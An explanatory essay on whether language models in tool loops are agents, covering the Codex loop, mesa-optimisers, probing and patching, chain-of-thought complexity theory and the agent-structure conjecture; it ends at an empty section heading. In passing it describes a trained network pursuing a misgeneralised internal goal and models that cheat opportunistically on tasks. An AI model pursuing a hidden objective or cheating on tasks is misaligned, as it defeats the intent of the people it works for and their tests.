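# Do written reasoning and tool loops make language models agents, and how can agent structure in them be measured?

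## The models, the loop around them, and what counts as an agent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces probabilities for what comes next. By itself it does nothing else. Companies now sell these models inside ordinary programs that give them tools and call them repeatedly. The resulting products, such as the programming tools Codex from OpenAI and Claude Code from Anthropic, can work for hours on a job that a user described in one line. People call these products agents, but they disagree about whether the word fits the network itself or only the whole arrangement of network, text and program. The answer matters for safety because a system with a goal built into it may keep pursuing that goal in places where nobody has tested it, while a system that got its goal from a line of text may drop it when the text changes.

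### From a forward pass to a chain of thought

A model takes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network over its input is a forward pass. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, write out what one layer does in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. With small technical steps left out, it is

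$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors as they leave layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) carries information from one position in the text to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream, so that later layers can draw on anything an earlier layer wrote there. After the last layer the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token it knows. The numbers that arise along the way are the activations, and they differ with every input. The weights are the numbers that training settled, and they stay the same from one forward pass to the next.

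To produce a sentence, a program draws one token from the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes. A chain of thought (called a scratchpad in older papers) is text that the model writes before its answer or action and that later passes take as input. Given 17 × 24, a model may first write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. The pass that begins the final answer then has both products in its input.

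Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Many then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores. The model writes many attempts at a problem, including a chain of thought. A program checks the result of each attempt, such as whether code passes its tests, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. When the score depends only on the result, nobody prescribes the steps that lead to it. Models trained this way tend to write long chains of thought without being asked, and to go back over their own work. If a goal ever gets into the weights, one would most expect it to happen during reinforcement learning, because the scores go to whole courses of action rather than single tokens.

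The last piece is the scaffold, or harness, an ordinary program around the model that supplies instructions, runs the tool calls, returns the results and calls the model again.

### One task through the loop

Suppose one test fails in a programmer's small calendar library, and the programmer asks OpenAI's Codex to find the failing test and repair the code without changing the tests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of the product, describes how Codex handles a request in enough detail to follow this task through.

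Before sending the programmer's request to the model, the scaffold puts it at the end of a list that holds general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the permissions in force and the current folder. At this point the goal is in the text. The model's weights hold general knowledge of programming and calendars, but probably nothing about this particular library. The scaffold can run commands. The library's files are on the disk, and the model cannot read them until someone or something copies them into the text.

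Then the model writes in its reasoning that it will run all the tests first to see which one fails. The habit of testing before editing comes from the weights, and perhaps partly from the instructions. The plan for this bug exists only as text. Codex receives the reasoning as a short readable summary with an encrypted part attached, and sends both back with the next request, so later forward passes can build on reasoning that the programmer never sees in full.

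After the reasoning, the model writes a tool call, a few structured tokens that name the tool (a command line) and the command (run the tests). The call has no effect until the scaffold recognises it, checks it against the permissions and executes it. The result comes back as text. One test failed because the function returned 28 days for February 2000 instead of 29. The scaffold appends this result to the history and sends the whole history again, because Codex keeps its requests stateless, meaning that no request relies on the server remembering an earlier one. The server may reuse stored computation from the previous call to save money, but this adds no information because it follows from the weights and the earlier text.

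With the result in its input, the model writes that the code must have the century rule wrong (years divisible by 100 are not leap years unless 400 divides them too), asks for the file, finds the missing exception and requests an edit. If the edit then breaks a billing module that relied on the wrong date, the job grows, and the model calls a tool to save a note: "leap-year rule fixed, billing module still to do, do not touch the tests." Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this practice structured note-taking. The note stays on disk and has no effect until a later step puts it back into the model's input.

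Every model has a context window, the limited stretch of text it can read at once, and a long job fills it. When the history passes a set length, the scaffold starts context compaction, which replaces the history with a summary of it or a selection from it. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the model writes the summary, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and dropping redundant tool output. It then continues with the summary and the five files it opened last. Codex once did much the same at the user's command. It now compacts automatically through a special OpenAI service, which returns a shorter list that includes an encrypted item. The scaffold triggers compaction, but the ability to summarise is in the model's weights. If the new text omits the programmer's condition about the tests, the next forward pass has no access to that condition unless the note on the disk is read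 back into the context.

On the next call, the model gets the shortened history, fixes the billing module and has the tests run again, and they pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call. This ends the loop because, according to Bolin, the scaffold keeps calling the model until a reply contains no tool call.

The weights were the same at the end of this job as at the start, and the same as for every other user of that model. Everything specific to this job, including its aim, was in the text and on the disk. The engineers who build these systems use the word agent for different things. Bolin writes of "our agent (or “harness”)", meaning the program. Anthropic settles on "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", meaning the combination of the large language model (LLM) and the program. The division of labour between weights and text also changes. Anthropic's *The new rules of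 context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models. One reading is that newer weights supply habits that older models had to get from text.

### Behaviour and structure

A thermostat turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off above it. You can predict what it will do, even after somebody opens a window, by assuming that its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees. Behaviour is agent-like when it can be predicted well by assuming that the system pursues a goal. Agent structure means internal parts that represent a goal and the world and use both to choose actions. The thermostat has at most the beginnings of this structure in its setting and a metal strip that bends with heat. A lighted match held under it would turn the heating off even in a freezing room, because the thermostat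 does not compare possible actions or predict their results.

Chess gives a cleaner case. A table could list positions and the move that a certain strong engine would play in each. The engine itself works through the legal moves and the replies to them, scores the resulting positions, and picks the move with the best prospects. The two play identically on every position in the table, but only the engine has a representation of the board, a rule for how moves change it, and a score to maximise. The engine can therefore also choose a move in positions missing from the table, and there will be many of these because chess has far too many positions for anyone to list. Changing the aim also separates the two. Reversing the engine's scoring so that it plays to lose changes its play everywhere at once, whereas the table would need a new move in row after row.

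*Behavior versus structure*, an entry in a wiki on the theory of agents, uses functions to define behaviour as the set of input-output pairs and structure as the mechanism that produces them. Different mechanisms can produce the same pairs, as when two sorting methods return the same ordered list by different steps. Tests sample only some of the pairs, so what a system does on untested inputs depends on its mechanism. This seems right, but the entry's claim that agent structure implies agent-like behaviour in general is more doubtful. A game engine with a bad scoring rule or a wrong model of the board still searches thoroughly but plays nonsensical moves.

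The best-known attempt to define this structure is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper counts a system as an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the optimising. Training a network is itself a search through possible weights, and it may produce a network that carries out its own search. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is internal optimiser. A model that stores a separate answer for each input, as the chess table does, can never be one. Evan Hubinger told AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, that the definition was "very mechanistic". He contrasted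 it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having goals when doing so predicts its behaviour.

Hubinger and colleagues insist on looking inside the network because, they argue, training selects a network by its outputs and not by the objective it computes with. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will score the same. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, the first will go to the door and the second, just as skilfully, to something red. After training, the reward no longer influences what the two networks do, but their internal objectives do, and good behaviour in the red-door mazes could not have shown which objective a network had. A network that had only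 learned a collection of rules for those mazes might get lost in the new one, which is a different and usually less worrying failure.

The paper also offers a rough model of when training would favour search over ready-made rules. Let an environment contain $N$ situations that each need their own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimisation to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can itself apply $x$ bits on the spot costs $f(x)$, and whatever remains goes to tuning rules, spread over all the situations. Each situation then gets

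$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, take $P = 1000$ and a search network that uses 400 of it to apply 10 bits in each situation. With 10 situations, rules alone give 100 bits each and the search network gives 70. With 100 situations, rules give 10 and the search network gives 16, so more variety favours search. The model assumes that every situation needs a wholly different policy. This is its weak point, because rules that carry over between situations would make the training budget go much further. The authors call it a toy model with questionable assumptions.

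Two more points in the paper apply to the loop, although it predates products like Codex. First, a system that can save intermediate results and return to them can carry out a more complicated search, which makes internal optimisation more likely. A chain of thought or a file of notes lets a model do this. Second, a network has less need to learn search if programmers write it into the system by hand, as in a scaffold that tries several solutions and keeps the one that passes the tests. A scaffold could therefore make internal optimisation either more or less likely. According to a footnote in the paper, it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. The paper also acknowledges that, without a precise definition, it is hard to tell whether a given network is an optimiser at all.

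### Reading a network and altering it

To look for such structure, researchers need access to the activations. They can then train a probe, a small classifier that predicts one piece of information from the activations. The simplest probe computes $W h_\ell + b$, a weighted sum of the numbers at one layer plus a constant, and converts the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain the information, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a network that adds three numbers. One internal unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, another holds the sum of all three, and the output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit predicts the partial sum without error, even though that unit has no effect on the output.

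Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation. The experimenter saves an activation from a run on one input, substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run on a second input, and checks whether the output changes. A network that adds the first two numbers and then the third stores an intermediate sum of 3 on the input 1, 2, 3 and outputs 6. Replacing that 3 with the 9 from a run on 4, 5, 6 changes the output to 9 + 3 = 12. Patching the ignored unit in the miniature network in the same way leaves the output at 6. With language models, the inputs are pairs of similar prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They copy activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and observe how the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" change.

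Trained networks also contain information that a probe can read but that does not affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined an image model that counts objects. In its last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that showed the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, though probes recovered little. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared truthful and deceptive answers from a language model and found that many of the features a probe relied on behaved like readouts, with little sign that they drove the answers. A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend training it on random labels too and reporting the difference in accuracy. A model whose prompt contains an instruction will very likely carry some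 trace of it in its activations, so finding that trace with a probe does not show that a goal is influencing the model's behavior.

Patching results can also mislead. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into a run without it tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results can differ. If either of two parts can produce the behaviour, disabling one may change little because the other takes over. Results also hold only for the kind of prompts in the experiment, which limits their use in predicting how a system will act in new situations.

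### Four answers in dispute

Some researchers and engineers hold that the loop makes the agent, and that a model outside it only predicts text and has no goals. Others think training has put the agent in the weights, either as the network's own goals or as a skill at simulating characters who have goals. A more deflationary view is that the network contains only many shallow rules, each useful for a narrow range of inputs, which together look like planning. Those who follow Dennett think agency is a description that an observer chooses because it predicts well, and that there is no further fact inside the machine to discover. Some of these views are compatible. For example, a network of shallow rules could sit inside a loop that, taken as a whole, is an agent.

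## What written steps let a transformer compute

A transformer uses the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. Each layer updates all positions in parallel, using only the output of the layer below. A longer input therefore adds parallel computation but does not lengthen the longest chain of steps that must run in order. If a network searches for ways to reach a goal, the search must either fit into that chain or continue in the text the model writes.

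Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and each instruction in a list swaps two cups. The obvious way to find where the ball ends up is to follow it through the list one swap at a time. A shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, combine those in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a list of 1,000 swaps. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a transformer's number of layers is fixed. Some tasks have better shortcuts. For example, a network can check whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones by counting them all at once. Fixed depth is a problem only for tasks that have no shortcut of this kind.

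A chain of thought removes the limit, because each written token enters the next forward pass at the first layer. If the model writes down where the ball is after each swap, each pass only needs to compute one swap. With $T$ written tokens, the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows from the number of layers to roughly $T$ times that number.

### How the power grows with the number of steps

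Complexity theory classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the input. Researchers usually compare a transformer's forward pass to a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve with a fixed depth and a polynomial number of gates, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length $n$. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The smaller class AC⁰ does not allow MAJORITY gates. Attention averages over positions, which is somewhat like taking a majority vote, so it is not surprising that transformers fall near TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside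 TC⁰.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the number of steps a transformer may write affects what it can compute.

| Written steps on an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | Nothing outside L |
| About $n$ | Every regular language, but nothing that needs memory growing faster than $n$ |
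| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |

L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, enough for a few pointers into the input. P is the class it can solve in polynomial time. A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check while reading the input once. The cups problem is regular because the ball has only five possible places. Most complexity theorists believe that this problem lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it, so the gain from a linear number of steps depends on a conjecture.

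The table follows from a more general result. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps, and let TIME and SPACE be the sets that a Turing machine can solve within a given time or memory. Then

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n), \qquad \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2+n^2)$$

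where the tilde means that logarithmic factors do not count. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

To prove the first inclusion, Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer that imitates such a machine. Each written token records one step, namely the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. The text never contains the tape itself. The network has to work out where the head is now and what the tape holds there. It finds the position by attending to all the moves so far, each of which counts as +1 or −1. Attention returns an average, though, so position 3 comes out as 0.3 after ten steps and as 0.15 after twenty. The remedy is what the two authors call the layer-norm hash,

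$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)}{\lVert (x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)\rVert}$$

which stays the same when both entries shrink by the same factor. Pairing each average with 1 divided by the number of steps gives $\phi(0.3,\,0.1) = \phi(0.15,\,0.05) = \phi(3,\,1)$. Two of these vectors have an inner product of 1 only if they stand for the same position, so attention can single out the latest step that wrote there and retrieve the symbol.

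The upper limits come from simulating the transformer on an ordinary computer. The computer runs each of the $n + t(n)$ forward passes, and each pass looks back over at most that many positions, which gives the squared term in the time limit. The computer needs to store only the tokens, because it can recompute the network's internal values from them.

Merrill and Sabharwal's hand-built network is idealised in several ways. Its attention is saturated, meaning each head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects and gives the others none, whereas attention in a real model gives every position some weight. A position cannot attend to itself. The network can normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole, and the precision of its numbers grows with $\log(n + t(n))$. The upper limits do not depend on these assumptions about attention or normalisation. *A Tight Hierarchy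 for Chain of Thought* (2026) still assumes the same precision, saturated attention and a similar form of normalisation.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes an assumption closer to real hardware, that every arithmetic result is rounded to a fixed number of digits. A single pass can then solve only problems in AC⁰, roughly because a number with a fixed number of digits cannot hold an exact count of a long input. Adding a number of written steps proportional to $\log n$ does not help. But with $T$ steps, and vectors whose length grows with $\log n$, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit of $T$ gates can solve. One can picture each token as the output of one gate, which later passes look up. With polynomially many steps this gives the class P/poly, which is larger than P because the circuits for different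 input lengths need not have anything in common. Because the vectors grow with the input length, the theorem covers a family of networks, one for each length, rather than a single model.

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks. One was addition with remainders, which has a shortcut of fixed depth. The other three were composing permutations (the cups), squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a circuit given in the input. On these three, transformers that answered directly needed many layers or failed, while those that wrote out the steps succeeded with only a few. This is better evidence than the theorems alone, although each network learned a single task from many synthetic examples.

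These theorems all describe inputs that grow without limit. For any fixed length, a big enough network could store every answer in a table, so the theorems do not give the length at which a particular 96-layer model has to fail. They also don't account for whether the number of steps is practical. Merrill and Sabharwal's general method for checking whether a set of one-way roads leads from one point to another takes up to $n^2$ written steps, or up to 100 million forward passes for an input of 10,000 tokens.

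### Searching a graph

Suppose a prompt lists the one-way roads A→B, A→C, B→D, D→B, C→E and E→F, and asks for a way from A to F. Computer scientists call this kind of map a directed graph and call its places nodes. Depth-first search follows roads to new places for as long as it can, then backs up to try another road. From A it goes to B and then D, where the only road leads back to B. It backs up to B and then to A, tries C, and reaches F through E. Written out, the search is A, B, D, B, A, C, E, F.

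Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, describe a two-layer transformer that produces this kind of trace. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so that the vector for the end of a road also holds its start, and the vector for each node in the trace also holds the node before it. The second layer has two attention heads. The forward head adds a high score to every node that a road connects to the current one, and removes the score of every node already in the trace. The backtracking head adds a lower score to the node from which the search first reached the current one. When the trace reaches D, the only road leads to B, which is already in the trace and so has no forward score. B still has the highest score because of the backtracking head, so the search returns there. At B, the trip to D and the return cancel out in the backtracking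 head, which leaves A with the highest score.

The network reconstructs the state of the search from the trace on each pass, because it keeps no list of visited nodes between passes. It uses the same two layers for every move. Each node appears in the trace once when the search enters it and at most once more for each return from one of its branches, so a full search of $N$ nodes takes fewer than $2N$ moves. This trace is far shorter than that of Merrill and Sabharwal's general method, but the vectors need room for every node, so the network must grow with the graph. Ma and Sojoudi prove that with only one layer, on graphs with many edges, the product of heads, vector length and digits per number would have to grow with $N^2$, compared with $N \log N$ for two layers.

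In this two-layer network, the target has no influence on the choice of the next move. It only determines when the search stops. Deeper networks can use it. With $k$ layers, for any $k$ of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network that checks before each move whether the target is within

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps by way of some unvisited neighbour. If so, the network moves to such a neighbour, and otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. The early layers collect, for each node, the nodes one step away. Each further layer doubles that radius, because combining what lies within $r$ steps of a node with what lies within $r$ steps of those nodes gives everything within $2r$. Five layers look 5 steps ahead and eight layers look 33.

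On the small map, a four-layer network can search 3 steps ahead, just enough to find F from A through C. It writes A, C, E, F and skips the dead end. If the target is D, it goes to B first. The network has a map and a target, and it compares options. This is close to a small-scale agent structure, although people built it in by hand.

If the target is 40 steps away and the network has five layers, no neighbour passes the test for most of the way, so the network would have no basis for choosing a neighbour if it had to answer at once. With a written trace, it can keep exploring, leave dead ends, and avoid going in circles until some neighbour lies within four steps of the target. It can then move towards the target, though perhaps not by the shortest route, because the test checks only whether the target is in range.

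Thirteen layers would cover any route in a graph of 1,000 nodes without written steps, and GPT-3 already had 96. But the construction needs the whole graph in the prompt and an entry for every node in its vectors. It also lets attention look forward as well as back, while language models usually only look back. In chess, or in the repair of a large program, nobody can list all the positions or possible edits beforehand. Written steps seem hardest to replace in searches like these, which have to produce their options as they go.

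Ma and Sojoudi studied training only for the two-layer network, not the look-ahead one. They trained just the part of its second layer that determines which positions attend to which, and fixed the rest by hand. Their training data consisted of correct search traces on a single shape of graph with the labels shuffled. In simulations with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions, which came from 300 random graphs, many with loops that the training graph lacked. So training can produce a search procedure that works on new graphs, at least when the data spell out correct searches and most of the network is already set, which are very different conditions from those under which large language models learn.

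### What trained models do with the room

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give a simple case from practice. They asked for the value of

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x}$$

at $x = \pi$. The answer is 1, because the fraction simplifies to $(x+1)/x$. GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time did not get this right even once when they answered directly. Writing out the steps makes it an easy exercise.

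The paper then distinguishes finished solutions from the work that leads to them. Its example is a problem about a rotating line from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. The solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the more than 600 participants found it, and most tried approaches that failed. Textbooks print solutions without the failed attempts, so a model that learns from them can learn to write solutions but sees few examples of searching for one. Xiang and colleagues propose training on text that includes the search, with its dead ends and backtracking. They call this text Meta Chain-of-Thought.

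They also argue that OpenAI's o1 models, released in 2024, already wrote this way. On the easiest level of a set of competition problems, o1 models produced about as many tokens as human solutions contain. On harder levels they produced many more, and their lead over most other models grew. Xiang and colleagues report a similar pattern with mazes: as the mazes get larger, models that write out the search pull ahead of models that answer directly. The theory would predict this, since a maze is a graph. Token counts are weaker evidence, because a long calculation without any search would also produce more text on harder problems. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which worked examples helped a model even when their reasoning was wrong, so part of the benefit of written steps may not depend on their content.

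Some of the search can also happen outside the model. Xiang and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics problems until it solved about 40% of a test set with one attempt per problem. With 64 attempts per problem, it solved close to 85% at least once. A scaffold that could recognise a correct attempt would therefore raise the score from about 40% to close to 85%. Tests can do this for code, but recognising a correct proof in ordinary prose may be as hard as finding one.

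The hand-built networks also never make mistakes, unlike trained ones. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, studied errors on tasks like arithmetic, where a model has to repeat simple operations and only one output is correct. They argue that small errors in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and the model writes a wrong token. They relate accuracy to the complexity of the task using two parameters, a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. A simpler calculation shows why long chains are fragile. If each step were right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps would be free of errors only 37% of the time. A trained model can sometimes detect a mistake and go back, but the Turing machine construction has no mechanism for this.

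### A store of shallow circuits

Some writers on AI alignment consider the limits of a single pass central to whether language models are agents. In their view, a language model is a vast collection of circuits, each a set of weights that together carry out one small job. Because the circuits share neurons, a network can hold more circuits than it has neurons. Training, especially reinforcement learning, has made the circuits composable, so one can continue from text that another produced. Each circuit can carry out only a short sequence of steps. In a typical matrix multiplication, GPT-3 computes each output by adding 12,288 terms, which takes about 14 rounds of adding in pairs. With a handful of such operations in each of 96 layers, a single pass takes several thousand rounds, while an ordinary program can run for billions of steps.

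The view also holds that there is a bottleneck between passes. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows at most 17 bits per token, and since text is fairly predictable, proponents estimate that each written token passes on only about ten. A deep search over a rich model of the world would have to pass information through this channel repeatedly. Proponents think that models behave as this limit would suggest. A model that fails at a task often tries one strategy after another and makes little use of the details of the last failure. When it cheats, it seems to do so opportunistically, with little attempt to hide the cheating afterwards or fit it into a larger plan. If this is right, making a model safe would mostly mean weakening the bad circuits one by one, which would take a lot of computation but would not require developers to overcome an adversary. Proponents admit that long chains of thought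 complicate this view.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay, makes the related claim about behaviour that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contain tasks that are similar enough. The essay allows that a model can do a rare task, such as multiplying two particular numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia, by breaking it into common ones. That exception is large because, unlike the chess table, a table whose entries can be chained covers many cases that nobody put into it.

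Critics of the shallow-circuit view point out that later passes receive the internal states from earlier positions through attention, as well as the written token. For GPT-3, these states are 12,288 numbers per layer and position, or nearly 200,000 bits at 16 bits each, though a later pass may be able to use only part of this. The states add memory, but they do not remove the limit on serial steps. The output of layer 40 at one position is available at later positions only from layer 41 upwards. Any chain of computation that runs through attention alone therefore ends at the last layer, and only a written token can carry its result back to the first.

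How much a token's small capacity matters depends on how much information each step has to record. Ma and Sojoudi's network writes only the name of one node per move, which would take about ten bits in a graph of 1,000 nodes, the same as the estimate for a token. It can still search the whole graph because it rereads the entire trace at every step. Each pass can add only about ten bits to the trace, but after 1,000 tokens the trace could hold 10,000 bits.

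The same network is a counterexample to the claim that shallow parts rule out search, since its two layers, reused for every move, carry out a complete search. A Turing machine is a more extreme example, because its rules are a small lookup table and everything else is on the tape. People also plan, despite having a small working memory and relying on rules of thumb. So even if the shallow-circuit view is correct about the forward pass, a model together with its text could contain a search. The view is right that such a search would run through the text and would not be complete inside one pass, and I think many of its critics would agree.

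Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the theory's upper limits and its constructions have different implications for trained models. An upper limit holds for every setting of the weights, including those that training produces. So if a problem needs more serial steps than one pass allows, a model that solves it must pass intermediate results through text or tools, though perhaps not in a form that a person would recognise. The constructions prove only that some setting of the weights would let a model with a scratchpad perform a computation, and training may never find that setting. Determining what a trained model computes requires experiments that alter its written reasoning and studies of its internal circuits.

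## When agent-like behaviour implies agent structure

Experiments on trained networks are slow, and each one covers a single network. If someone proved that every system that reaches its goals reliably enough must have agent structure, researchers could establish that structure from behavioural tests, without examining each network's internals. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, a wiki entry from a research group that studies the theory of agents, calls this claim a "pre-formal conjecture". Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the same field, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but he left both terms undefined. Dovetail expects either answer to be useful. If the answer is yes, a system's performance puts a lower limit on how much of an agent it is. If it is no, some systems could perform well almost everywhere without being agents, and they would probably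 be safer.

### From a question to a possible theorem

John Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, proposed a more specific version. He conjectures that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. The search process can be any part that accepts problems from a broad range, returns plans that solve them, and exchanges almost nothing else with the rest of the system. It need not list actions one by one. The world model is another such part, which takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Proving that a system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not count as proving the conjecture.

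Readers of the post suggested counterexamples, including a nuclear bomb, which changes distant objects without a plan, and a program that waits a day and then breaks into thousands of computers through one security flaw, without a model of anything. Both are fairly easy to exclude, because the bomb does the same thing whatever its surroundings and the program fails once somebody fixes the flaw.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Alex Flint raises an objection that is harder to answer. Flint describes a procedure that starts with any plan, samples some possible models of the world, and scores each by how well it fits the observations. It then adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each sampled world, giving more weight to those with better scores, and repeats. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent that first worked out what the world was like, but it never stores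 an overall picture of the world and needs more computation. A theorem that modelling and planning are separate parts would therefore have to involve efficiency, and Flint says it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version keeps them separate.

In 2024 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to find out what a theorem would have to state. Its leader, Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, uses the word policy for anything that receives observations, updates an internal state and outputs actions. The class of policies $\Pi$ should include tables, perfect planners, approximate planners and neural networks. Every policy runs in every environment of some class for $t$ steps and gets one overall score. The filter then keeps the policies that come close to the ideal score and have a short enough description.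 In symbols, the survivors are

$$\{\pi \in \Pi : \mathrm{gap}(\pi,t) \le \eta, \ \ \mathrm{length}(\pi) \le \ell\}$$

where the gap is the distance from ideal performance. Let $S(\pi)$ be the degree of agent structure, 1 for an ideal agent and 0 for a table. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function $s$ such that every survivor has $S(\pi) \ge s(t,\eta,\ell)$, with $s$ approaching 1 as the runs get longer, the permitted gap shrinks and the length limit tightens. Someone who knew a network's size, its running time and its performance could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

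No ten-line program performs well on many tasks, so Altair keeps the length limit above the length of at least one actual agent. The environments also have to vary. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that always followed the left wall would solve every one.

The largest gap is that nobody has defined $S$. The team's working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values, but this does not yet give a value of $S$ for an arbitrary program. Altair says the result is not even a conjecture, because most of the objects in it are undefined. Some policies may also perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure.

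### The giant lookup table

A lookup table like the chess table can reproduce the behaviour of any policy that does well for a limited time, by listing an action for every possible sequence of observations. Agent-like behaviour therefore does not imply agent structure without further conditions.

One reply is that the lookup table would be too big. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure?* (Tyler Tracy, 2024) gives the example of adding two numbers of up to ten digits. A table would need $10^{20}$ entries, while the method taught in primary school takes a few lines of code. If we know that a program that adds these numbers is short, we can rule out a table.

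Alfred Harwood (2025), in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, calculated how short is short enough. Suppose a program has answered $M$ test questions correctly, and all the questions and answers differ from one another. A table needs $2M$ entries, and even the best encoding spends $\log_2(2M)$ bits on each, which makes

$$2M\log_2(2M)$$

bits in total. For a million questions this is about 42 million bits, or 5 megabytes. A smaller program that passes the test cannot be a pure table. The bound is weak for large networks. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and at 16 bits each it would have to answer nearly 40 billion different questions before its size ruled out a table of the questions tested. But nobody can build a table for all the questions a user might ask, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens.

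A language model is therefore not a pure lookup table, but this does not make it an agent. Harwood discusses a program that squares the last digit of a number by computing the digit and then looking up its square in a ten-row table. Most real programs mix calculation and lookup in a similar way, and a network of shallow circuits would too. Tracy notes a similar difficulty with a program that wins at the racing game Mario Kart. The program might be tracking its rivals and planning ahead, or it might just be reacting quickly.

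A second reply is that a large table is very unlikely to be right by chance. Suppose a table has 1,000 rows, each with one good action and one bad one. Filling it at random gives the right action in every row about once in $10^{301}$ attempts. A short program that computes the action has far fewer details to get right, so we would expect few of the short programs that pass a hard test to have passed by luck. This is part of the reason for Altair's length limit. However, training adjusts billions of weights rather than drawing short programs at random, and it is an open question whether this favours short descriptions strongly enough for the argument to work.

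The third reply concerns where a good table would come from. Somebody has to run a chess engine to fill in the chess table. One can widen the conjecture to cover this case, so that agent-like behaviour implies agent structure either in the system or somewhere in its history. A wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus would fit the wider conjecture, because the search that produced the routine happened during the wasp's evolution.

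The widened conjecture is too broad to be useful for judging a language model. People wrote most of the model's training text, and its training algorithm searched for good weights, so every language model has agents and optimisers in its history. The conjecture would therefore be true of all of them and would not distinguish a network that plans from one that repeats. This distinction matters for safety because, as *Behavior versus structure* argues, a system with agent structure should keep behaving like an agent on inputs that nobody has tried.

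### What a capable agent must know about its world

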